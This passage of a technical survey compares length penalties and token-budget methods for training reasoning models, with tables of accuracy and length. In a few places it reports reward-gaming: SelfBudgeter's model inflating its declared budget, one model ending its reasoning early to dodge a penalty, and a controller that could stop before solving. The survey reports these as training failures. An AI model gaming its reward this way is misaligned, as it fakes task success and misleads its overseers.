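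Other methods besides Metis have this problem. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied six published rewards to the same group of ten responses. Eight were correct, with lengths from 1,200 to 6,400 tokens, and two were short and wrong. The six rewards were Arora and Zanette's; L1-Max, a version of L1 that treats the requested length as an upper limit; ALP, which increases its penalty with the solve rate; HAPO, which compares each response with the shortest correct one found so far; ShorterBetter, which aims for the length of the shortest correct response in the group; and LASER-D, which gives a bonus for staying under a target length.

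| Reward | Score of the 6,400-token correct response | Score of the better wrong response | Advantage of the 6,400-token correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 0.63 | 0 | −0.02 |
| ALP | 0.49 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| HAPO | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| L1-Max | 0 | 0 | −1.48 |
| ShorterBetter | −3.2 | 0 | −2.53 |
| LASER-D | 1.0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Four of the six rewards pass the ranking test in this group, but all six fail the advantage test. Discouraging a 6,400-token answer may be reasonable when 1,200 tokens are enough. HAPO's result is harder to defend because six of the eight correct responses got negative advantages. A strong penalty can also make a correct response's advantage negative at a lower solve rate. In another example from Li and colleagues, three of six responses were correct, and a length penalty changed the advantage of the longest correct one from +1 to −0.17.

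Vollmer suspected this effect when a copy of Metis-1.6, trained to specialise in reasoning, improved and then declined. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond | HMMT February 2026 | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialist training | 35.86% | 12.12% | 978 |
| Step 40 | 43.94% | 36.36% | 1,122 |
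| Step 50 | 41.41% | 42.42% | 1,002 |
| Step 78 | 34.34% | 24.24% | 676 |

By step 78 the average solve rate had passed 56.7%, and some groups were above two thirds. Vollmer blames the negative advantages for the decline and notes that the model at step 40 was already concise and did much better. The timing fits that explanation, but this was a single run, the HMMT scores appear to come from only 33 questions, and the length budget of 1,240 tokens at step 78 may have caused some of the decline.

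The repair was to clamp any negative advantage of a correct response to zero. Training still reinforces short correct responses and discourages wrong ones. Vollmer used this clamp for later specialists in code, knowledge and tool use. The knowledge specialist scored 33.33% on HMMT after 18 steps, up from the same starting score of 12.12%. However, it had different training data, and Vollmer never reran the reasoning specialist with the clamp, so nobody has tested the repair on the failure that prompted it.

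*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets a weaker requirement. It calibrates the penalty so that a response of average length for its group, with the group's highest reward, would keep a non-negative advantage. Longer correct responses can still get a negative advantage, which the paper acknowledges may be unavoidable when, for example, 15 of 16 responses are correct.

### Normalising correctness and length separately

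When a model has several rewards, trainers usually add them up before GRPO computes the advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this discards information. For example, with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, the responses' totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. The better response gets an advantage of +1 by the formula given earlier in both cases, even though it earned both rewards in the second. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), computes an advantage for each reward separately, adds these together and rescales the sums across the batch. Before rescaling, the response that earned both rewards gets +2 instead of +1.

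In mathematics experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, a response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer tied with a long correct one. Giving the length point a weight below 1 breaks the tie, but weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either GRPO or GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while the correctness score dropped.

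They then gated the length reward so that only correct responses could earn it. These results are for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with equal weights on the two rewards.

| Measure | Starting model | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
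| AMC accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 85.9% |
| Minerva accuracy | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| OlympiadBench accuracy | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

Only gated GDPO matched or beat the starting model on all five benchmarks. The other three versions lost accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark. But the starting model is a lenient baseline, since the same 500 steps of training for correctness alone might have raised accuracy further. The gate also made the weight on length more useful. As Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered that weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of long responses rose steadily.

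Separate normalisation does not make the gated reward pass the advantage test. A long correct response earns the correctness point but not the length point. If q is the share of correct responses within the limit, its two advantages are

√((1 − p)/p) and −√(pq/(1 − pq)).

Their sum is negative when p > 1/(1 + q), and adding the rewards before normalising gives the same condition. When half the correct responses are within the limit, the threshold is two thirds, as in Metis-1.6. It falls towards one half as q approaches 1. GDPO and GRPO fail to protect long correct answers at the same solve rates, so GDPO's higher accuracy probably comes from the relative sizes of the advantages.

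### Comparing correct answers only with one another

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify a different problem with gated penalties. Wrong responses score 0 and so pull down the group's average penalty. If n of G responses are correct, a correct response of length L has an advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G) × average correct length),

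where γ is the penalty per token. The formula compares L with only a fraction of the average correct length. Take responses A and B from the first worked example, which are correct at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, along with two wrong responses and γ = 0.0001. Their advantages are +0.5 and +0.3. A comparison with the full average of 2,000 tokens would give +0.6 and +0.4. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline. It lowers both correct responses by the same amount, so it weakens the encouragement for being correct without changing how much training prefers A to B.

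Their remedy is Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), which computes an accuracy advantage over the whole group and a length advantage among the correct responses only. To compute the length advantage, DDCA measures how many standard deviations each correct response's length is above or below the average for correct responses. A sigmoid function converts this into a score between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of extreme lengths, and DDCA compares the score with the average score of the other correct responses. It then multiplies the length advantage by a fixed weight and by the solve rate, and subtracts the result from the accuracy advantage. Wrong responses have no length advantage. When every response in the group is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero, so long correct responses still get negative advantages.

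Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 2,470 competition questions and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| Linear length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 |

DDCA's accuracy test is fairer than GDPO's because it includes a model trained for correctness alone. DDCA matched that model's accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, while the linear penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. On a second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, DDCA used 26% fewer tokens than training on correctness alone and averaged 72.2% accuracy, compared with 72.5%.

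The solve-rate factor, rather than decoupling, seems to have preserved accuracy on hard questions. Without that factor, DDCA scored 21.9% on AIME 2025, the same as the starting model, while the full method scored 26.5%. With the factor but without decoupling, the model scored 25.4% and its responses were about 16% longer than the full method's, so decoupling mainly saved tokens. This fits poorly with the argument that dilution penalises correct answers too heavily, because removing decoupling should then have made responses shorter.

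### Why accuracy can still fall

Li and colleagues' method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), passes the advantage test by design. It gives each correct response a positive weight, larger for shorter responses, and normalises these weights among the correct responses alone, so a long correct response never gets a negative signal. Compared with the same method without a length reward, DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and accuracy fell by 2.6%. In the same study, Arora and Zanette's reward cut length by 38%, and accuracy fell by 7.1%. Protecting correct answers from negative signals may well have reduced the accuracy loss, but did not eliminate it.

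The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so if training strongly encourages short correct responses and only weakly encourages long ones, the long ones can become less likely. The same can happen with Vollmer's clamp, which doesn't encourage long correct responses at all. This matters most on hard questions, where a long trace may be the only way the model reaches the answer. With DRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.6% on the easy GSM8K benchmark while using 73% fewer tokens, but it lost more on harder benchmarks.

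Accuracy can also fall on subjects missing from the training questions. Before training the specialists, Vollmer put Metis-1.6 through a general stage of reinforcement learning with tightening limits on response length. Formatting and tool-use tasks made up 75% of the prompts and mathematics made up the rest, so none covered science. After 198 steps, the score on an instruction-following benchmark had risen from 71.07% to 84.48%. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, accuracy had fallen from 52.02% to 43.43%, and the median response was 5.2 times shorter. Checking the rewards and advantages during training could not have revealed this loss, because the training data included no science responses.

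## Training a model to follow a token budget given in the prompt

A length penalty sets the balance between brevity and accuracy during training, so every user gets the same one. A budget-conditioned model lets users partly control this balance by stating a number of tokens in the prompt. One user can ask for 500 tokens on a simple sum and another for 4,000 on an olympiad problem. Training for a single fixed budget doesn't give users this control, and *Budget Internalization* (2026) argues that it can lose the gains from longer reasoning.

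A token budget in the prompt works only if the model has learned to connect the number with the length of its response, because the number itself does not stop generation when the model reaches it.

### Stating a budget without special training

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested how well two Qwen3 models follow a token budget without being trained to do so. The prompt asked each model to keep its reasoning under a certain number of tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The results are averages over five random seeds.

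| Model | Requested tokens | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

With a budget of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that the prompt did not control length and that both models drifted towards a length set by the problem. This is slightly too strong, because the prompt asked for an upper limit, and using 735 tokens with a budget of 1,024 mostly complies with that. Changing the budget also had some effect, since quadrupling it lengthened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 70% and the larger model's by 42%. But a user who needs to stay within 256 tokens cannot rely on the prompt.

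Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and Verma attributes the differences to random variation. This provides little evidence about harder problems, because both models already solved at least nine in ten problems at the smallest budget.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that an explicit budget in the prompt did not reliably limit reasoning on programming tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that kept reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts until the serving software forced them to stop. It tentatively attributes this to too little reinforcement learning for the smallest models in those families.

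### How L1 learns to read a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They added "Think for n tokens" to each of 40,000 problems, drawing n uniformly at random from 100 to 4,000. The training data contained no worked solutions of the requested lengths, so the model had to learn to match them by trial and error, using GRPO.

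The first version, L1-Exact, receives the reward

R = r − α|n − L|

where r and L are the correctness reward and the response length, as before, and α is 0.0003. Unlike the fixed length penalty, this one also applies to responses that are too short. A correct response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.15 if the prompt asked for 500 and 0.90 if it asked for 4,000. No single habit of length scores well across such different requests, so the model has a reason to use the number.

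After 700 steps, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps to treat n as an upper limit. The reward for this second version, L1-Max, is

R = r × clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. Some prompts in this stage still asked for an exact length, and these kept the L1-Exact reward.

### When the length penalty exceeds the reward for a correct answer

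Training limited the model to a context of about 4,000 tokens, so a response could miss its target by nearly 4,000. The largest penalty under L1-Exact is therefore about

0.0003 × 4,000 = 1.2

which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens, a correct response of 4,000 tokens scores −0.17, while a wrong response of exactly 100 tokens scores 0. L1-Exact therefore fails the ranking test.

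A wrong response scores higher than a correct one whenever it is at least 3,334 tokens closer to the target. Within a 4,000-token limit, this can happen only for targets below about 667 or above about 3,333, roughly a third of those sampled. It should become rare as the model learns to stay near its target. The penalty weight is only slightly above 0.00025, the highest value at which a wrong response within that limit could never outscore a correct one.

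The problem grows with the range of lengths. *CODA* (2026) describes a later version of L1 that keeps the weight at 0.0003 but draws targets from 128 to 10,000 tokens. The penalty can then reach about 3, so missing the target can lower the reward about three times as much as getting the answer wrong.

L1-Max avoids this reversal because a wrong answer always scores 0 and a correct one never scores less. Aggarwal and Welleck give the value of α only for L1-Exact. If L1-Max uses the same value, a correct response scores 0.5 when it uses exactly its budget and 0, the same as a wrong answer, when it exceeds the budget by 1,667 tokens or more.

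L1-Max enforces a limit but also rewards correct responses for finishing under budget. A correct response that finishes 1,000 tokens under budget scores 0.8, compared with 0.5 for one that uses exactly its budget. LACONIC's clipped cost has no such effect, because it treats all responses within the budget alike.

### L1's accuracy

The fairest comparison for L1 is the same starting model trained further within the same 4,000-token context but without a length reward. On average across four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Exact scored about 1% below that model and L1-Max matched it. The loss on AIME was larger than the average. L1-Max often used far fewer tokens than L1-Exact, which has to use the same number on every question, however easy.

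| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained with a 24,000-token context | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Further training with a 4,000-token context, no length reward | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, asked for 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, asked for 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

Much of the drop from the starting model comes from the shorter context, which Aggarwal and Welleck chose to save computing time. Learning to follow budgets appears to have lowered scores by another three to seven points. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, so some of that loss may be noise, but it appears in both years and for both versions.

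With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of S1, a method that controls length without any training. S1 cuts off responses that are too long and adds the word "Wait" to prolong those that are too short. It did worse partly because it often interrupts the reasoning midway. L1-Max also beat a non-reasoning model of the same size, scoring 46.2% against 41.0% at around 730 tokens. Its training therefore taught it to reason briefly as well as when to stop.

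One example in the paper shows how a small budget can lead to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, L1-Exact set up the problem correctly but made an addition error of 100,000 and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and got the right answer, 540. Across many responses, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

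### L1's adherence

Aggarwal and Welleck report that on mathematics, L1-Exact's average response length over a whole dataset was within about 3% of the target. In that average, a response that is 20% too long cancels one that is 20% too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%. The table gives both measures, along with the results after 500 more steps of the same training.

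| Type of question | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error after 500 more steps | Root-mean-square error after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The mean is the right measure for someone paying for thousands of responses, and the root-mean-square error is the right measure for someone waiting for one. Adherence to the budget was much worse outside mathematics, the only subject in the training data. On general knowledge questions, the largest errors came at high budgets, probably because they rarely need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

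The additional training nearly halved the root-mean-square error on mathematics, but it slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that accuracy fell because a model that follows its budget more strictly is less free to spend extra tokens on a difficult problem.

### A few fixed targets on larger models

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics and programming problems with L1's exact-length reward. It replaced L1's continuous range of target lengths with a short list to make the task easier to learn. An experimental run used targets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the main run used five targets from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

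They kept the weight at 0.0003 but allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. If the prompt requested 2,000 tokens and the response used nearly 32,000, the penalty would be about 9. Even a correct response would then score about −8, far below a wrong answer of the requested length.

Even so, the model did not learn to follow its budget strictly. The length penalties declined over both runs, but much more slowly than in earlier trials with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore evaluated the model only with the longest target, 10,000 tokens. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 64.9% on AIME 2025, against 64.8%. The training therefore did not harm accuracy at this budget, but its effect at smaller budgets was not measured.

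Jaghouar and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suggest that length may need a stronger weight. This seems unlikely to be the main solution, because missing the budget by 3,333 tokens already cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. They also note that the runs were too short for the penalties to settle. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was less than a third of L1's, and this may also have slowed the model's progress.

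The Korean company NAVER Cloud used both of L1's rewards in sequence to train the reasoning model described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). Each prompt included the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N chosen from 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The model trained for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the L1-Max reward. The first stage was meant to teach it to control the length of its reasoning, and the second to shorten that reasoning wherever possible. This order makes sense because a reward that only favours short responses does little to teach the model to distinguish a budget of 8,192 tokens from one of 16,384. L1 was trained in the same order, with more than twice as many steps in the first stage.

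Treating the budget only as a limit from the beginning can also lead a model to close its reasoning block prematurely to avoid the penalty for exceeding it. This happened in early runs in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), which uses budgets of 1,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and gradually reduces the reward for responses that exceed them.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same incentive for a controller that steers another model's reasoning. If the only penalty is for going over budget, the controller can avoid it by stopping before the question is solved. The paper therefore penalises all answers that exceed the budget and wrong answers that leave much of it unused. A correct answer well under budget keeps its full reward, so the controller has a reason to continue on a hard question without being pushed to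 pad an easy one.

### Reminding the model how much budget remains

A model that reads a budget once has to keep track of its own length for thousands of tokens. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts reminders into the response as the model writes it. The serving software adds a special control token after each eighth of the budget, so a budget of 2,000 tokens has a reminder every 250 tokens. The same eight control tokens work for any budget because they mark fractions of it.

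The model first trained on 41,000 worked solutions with the control tokens already in place. In these examples, the budget was the length of the solution rounded up to the next multiple of 50, which taught the model to stop once it had finished instead of filling the remaining space. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

0.7 × correctness + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × length score

The length score is 1 when the response uses exactly its budget, and it falls much faster above the budget than below it. A response that uses half its budget scores 0.75, the same as one that exceeds it by 12.5%. At 25% over, the score reaches 0 and falls no further. A correct response therefore earns at least 0.70 whatever its length, and a wrong one at most 0.30, so this reward passes the ranking test by a wide margin.

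Wen and colleagues trained with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and mixed all four in a final stage. These are the results for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Budgets used in training so far | Accuracy at 2,000 | Finished within 2,000 | Accuracy at 10,000 | Finished within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 79.6% | 47.0% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
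| 6,000 and 4,000 | 80.0% | 62.8% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| 6,000 to 3,000 | 80.0% | 66.4% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 to 2,000 | 83.6% | 86.8% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| All four, then mixed | 81.6% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 97.2% |

Training on the smallest budget greatly improved adherence at 2,000 tokens but lowered accuracy at 10,000 by two points. The mixed stage recovered that accuracy but lost some of the adherence. In the final model, about one response in five still failed to finish within 2,000 tokens. The evaluation software stopped these responses and prompted for a final answer of up to 50 more tokens, so the accuracy figures depend partly on a hard cap.

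Averaged over MATH-500 and another competition set, BudgetThinker was 4.2% more accurate than its starting model and 5.7% more accurate than ThinkPrune. On AIME 2024, all three were about equally accurate. Wen and colleagues did not compare BudgetThinker with L1, which would have been the closest test. A version they trained without control tokens was less accurate. Reminders at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens also worked less well than reminders at each eighth of the budget.

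Similar reminders can help a model that works in many steps. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt states a total budget of tokens, steps or calls to other software. After each turn, the system tells the model how much is left.

### Letting the model set its own budget

A user often doesn't know how many tokens a question needs. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write its own token budget before the solution. A user who wants a particular length can fill in the budget instead.

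The model first learned the format from 3,630 solved problems, with the true length of each solution as its budget. The reinforcement learning reward then had three parts:

- A correct response scores between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how well its length fits the declared budget.
- A response loses 0.4 if its declared budget exceeds the length of the starting model's own correct answer to that question. If the starting model was wrong, any budget is acceptable.
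- A response in the wrong format scores −1.

Li, Dong and colleagues chose these numbers so that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. The lowest score for a correct response in the right format is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the highest score for a wrong response is 0.

However, the model could exploit this reward by declaring a larger budget instead of writing less, and later in training it did. The reward accepts lengths within a tolerance around the budget and is highest for correct responses at the lower end of that range. With a tolerance of 50%, a correct response therefore gets the highest reward when it uses half its declared budget. Li, Dong and colleagues responded by steadily shrinking the tolerance during training, from six times the budget to a tenth of it. A tolerance fixed at 20% shortened responses too much, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was only 10.0%, compared with 21.1% for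 the shrinking tolerance.

The table compares 1.5-billion-parameter models, with results averaged over three runs. L1-Max is the researchers' own reproduction, with a requested limit of 3,600 tokens.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.1% | 2,865 | 74.9% | 5,327 | 22.2% | 14,444 |
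| Rewards for correctness and format only | 84.6% | 1,258 | 76.3% | 3,123 | 20.0% | 11,095 |
| L1-Max | 79.6% | 572 | 76.7% | 1,753 | 17.9% | 5,214 |
| SelfBudgeter | 84.1% | 1,232 | 78.5% | 2,327 | 21.1% | 4,288 |

On GSM8K, training with the budget rewards gave nearly the same accuracy and response length as training for correctness and format alone. On the harder problems of AIME 2025, the budget rewards cut the average response length by 61% compared with that simpler training, and accuracy was 1.1 points higher, equivalent to one more correct response out of 90. This is good evidence that a model can save many tokens on mathematics without losing accuracy. On GPQA's science questions, SelfBudgeter used 72% fewer tokens than the starting model and scored slightly lower, at 30.7% compared with 33.0%.

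L1-Max averaged 5,214 tokens on AIME 2025, 45% over its limit. A limit in the prompt may fail on the problems where a user most needs one. But these figures come from a reproduction of L1, and the original might have done better.

The SelfBudgeter model that best followed its budget was not the most accurate. A version that learned the format from easy GSM8K problems stayed within 50% of its own budget on 96% of MATH problems, but solved only 63.5% of them. A version that began with harder problems solved 74.2% and stayed within that range on 78%. When the user supplied the budget to the first version, average length rose linearly with the requested budget but did not equal it. This relationship also differed between GSM8K and MATH, so choosing a budget that produces a desired length requires knowing how hard the questions are.

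The following table compares the most extreme scores that these rewards allow for responses in the correct format.

| Reward | Lowest score for a correct response | Highest score for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | about −0.2 | 0 |
| INTELLECT-2, main run | about −8 | 0 |
| L1-Max | 0 | 0 |
| SelfBudgeter | 0.10 | 0 |
| BudgetThinker | 0.85 | 0.30 |

All five rewards include a budget, but only the last two always rank a correct answer above a wrong one, because they limit how much a response can lose for its length. The penalties in L1-Exact and INTELLECT-2 grow with every token by which a response misses its budget. The experiments differ too much in their models, data and budgets to show how much accuracy this limit preserves. The limit is easy to add, though, and BudgetThinker improved its adherence to the budget with a length score worth only 0.15.

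### Effort levels in current models

Many current models offer named effort levels instead of a token budget. These give the user a rough choice between shorter and more thorough reasoning, but don't set a particular length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) covers settings from "none" to "max" and notes that the names mean different things for different models. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), medium effort is the same as high in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and extra-high is the same as high in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. In the physical reasoning tests of *CaveBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 472, 1,218 and 3,287 reasoning tokens at low, medium and high effort, and solved 59.5%, 67.0% and 74.0% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,786 tokens at low effort, more than GPT-6.1 Sol at medium. Raising its effort from medium to high added only 9% more tokens, and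 its accuracy fell from 21.5% to 8.0%. For Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle physics task, *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) found that low effort used about a fifth of the default's tokens and scored at most 11% of an expert's result. The three default runs ranged from 8% to 89%, too widely to tell whether higher effort helped.

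## Constraining average length with a self-adjusting penalty

A trainer who wants to cut the total cost of running a model may care more about the average length of its responses than the length of each one, so the model doesn't need to see a budget in its prompt. LACONIC applies a length penalty during training and adjusts the penalty's weight until the average length fits the budget. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a very similar method in *LEASH*. They also trained copies of their models with a fixed weight, which is the closest test so far of a length constraint against a fixed penalty.

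### One training step

Both methods start with a budget B, a multiplier λ and a step size η. They then repeat four operations:

1. The model writes several responses to each question in a batch.
2. Each response of length L receives the reward r − λ × max(0, (L − B)/B), where r is the reward for correctness.
3. GRPO, or its variant DAPO in the case of Leash, turns these rewards into advantages and updates the model.
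4. The multiplier changes to λ + η × (mean length/B − 1), where the mean covers the whole batch. It cannot go below zero or above a preset ceiling.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0.050. The mean lengths below are illustrative.

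| Update | Mean length | Mean length/B − 1 | Change in λ | New λ | Next reward for a correct 4,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +0.50 | +0.005 | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 2,400 | +0.20 | +0.002 | 0.057 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 1,600 | −0.20 | −0.002 | 0.055 | 0.945 |

Responses became 600 tokens shorter between the first and second updates, but the penalty rose because the average was still over budget. By the third update the average was 20% under budget, but the penalty was still higher than at the start. The multiplier responds late because it is a running total of past violations.

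The size of each step seems to matter little for the final model. Liu and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 with a budget of 1,500 tokens. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and the average length varied by less than 70 tokens.

The reward penalizes each response that exceeds the token budget, but the multiplier λ depends on the average length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, if half the responses have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000, the average equals the budget and λ doesn't change. Each long response still loses half of λ in reward, and the short ones get no bonus for being under budget.

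Leash also differs from LACONIC in how it scores wrong answers. It gives a correct response +1 and a wrong one −1, subtracts the length penalty, and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Li, Ma and colleagues say clipping protects against extreme rewards. Usefully, it also means Leash penalises only correct responses for length, because wrong ones are already at −1, while LACONIC penalises both. A long enough correct response can still fall to −1 and tie with a wrong one. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.3, this happens at about 30,700 tokens, close to the longest response that training allowed.

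### Why both methods clip the cost

The Lagrangian by itself gives a linear cost, (L − B)/B, which is negative for responses under budget, so subtracting it gives them a bonus. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a multiplier of 0.3, a ten-token response gains almost 0.3, whether or not it is correct. A correct response of 3,000 tokens still scores 0.7, so it outscores any wrong response in its group. But if every response in the group is wrong, the shortest gets the highest reward.

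The budget has no influence on this comparison. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant part of the cost and leaves

−λ × (L − mean length)/B.

This is the ordinary length penalty with a weight of λ/B. It favours shorter responses, however short they already are, until the multiplier λ reaches zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the linear cost on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with a budget of 550 tokens. During training, accuracy dropped from 40% to 8% and responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens on average. The model then recovered because the multiplier fell. At ten tokens, the average is 98% under budget, so the multiplier falls by nearly the full step size at every update, and once it reaches zero, training rewards only correctness. After 350 steps the model scored 37.2%, the same as a copy trained with the clipped cost, and its responses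 were almost the same length.

The linear cost did more lasting damage to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the model that L1 also started from. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, response length collapsed early in training. The final model scored 47.4% and averaged 3,281 tokens, while the model trained with the clipped cost scored 48.3% and averaged 2,119. A model trained with no length penalty averaged 3,484 tokens, so the linear cost seems to have barely shortened the final responses. Clipping made training much more stable in both experiments but improved the final result in only one.

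Clipping the penalty can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard task, the best way to use an average budget of 3,924 tokens was to spend 2,303 on easy questions and 5,545 on hard ones. A linear penalty averages zero over this mix, but a clipped one penalises the long responses to hard questions without crediting the short responses to easy ones. Easy responses can grow to 3,924 tokens without penalty, and each extra token adds a little accuracy, so the policy that maximises the penalised reward lengthens them. Hard responses must then shrink to 3,924 tokens to keep the average within budget. Average accuracy falls from 0.775 to 0.745, the same as with a separate limit on each task.

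In practice the loss may be smaller, because a model that overthinks gains no accuracy from writing more on an easy question. LACONIC's models kept their answers to easy questions short. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, they averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on AIME, which is harder.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on what clipping can cost. Let R be a policy's accuracy and C its average clipped cost. Let π* be the most accurate policy within the budget, and suppose training settles on a policy π′ with multiplier λ′. Since π′ is the best policy for that multiplier,

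R(π′) − λ′C(π′) ≥ R(π*) − λ′C(π*).

The cost C(π′) cannot be negative, so dropping it gives

R(π*) − R(π′) ≤ λ′C(π*).

In the two-task example, λ′ is about 0.29 and C(π*) is about 0.21. The theorem therefore limits the loss to at most 0.06, and the actual loss is 0.03.

To get a figure that requires no knowledge of λ′ or π*, Liu and colleagues take the worst case for both. The multiplier can be no higher than its ceiling, B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum response length. The average clipped cost of a policy within the budget can be no higher than (L_max − B)/L_max. A policy would reach that cost only if each response were either empty or of maximum length. Multiplying the two limits gives

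R(π*) − R(π′) ≤ B/L_max.

The main experiment used a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, so the bound is 0.5. This guarantees only that the trained model scores within 50 percentage points of the best policy for that budget. The models in this experiment scored about 50%, so a model that solved almost no problems could satisfy the bound.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and that it tightens when L_max is much larger than B. With an L_max of 32,000 tokens, the bound would be 0.0625. But the multiplier could then be at most 0.067, which may be too low to bring the average length within the budget, and the proof requires the average to be within it.

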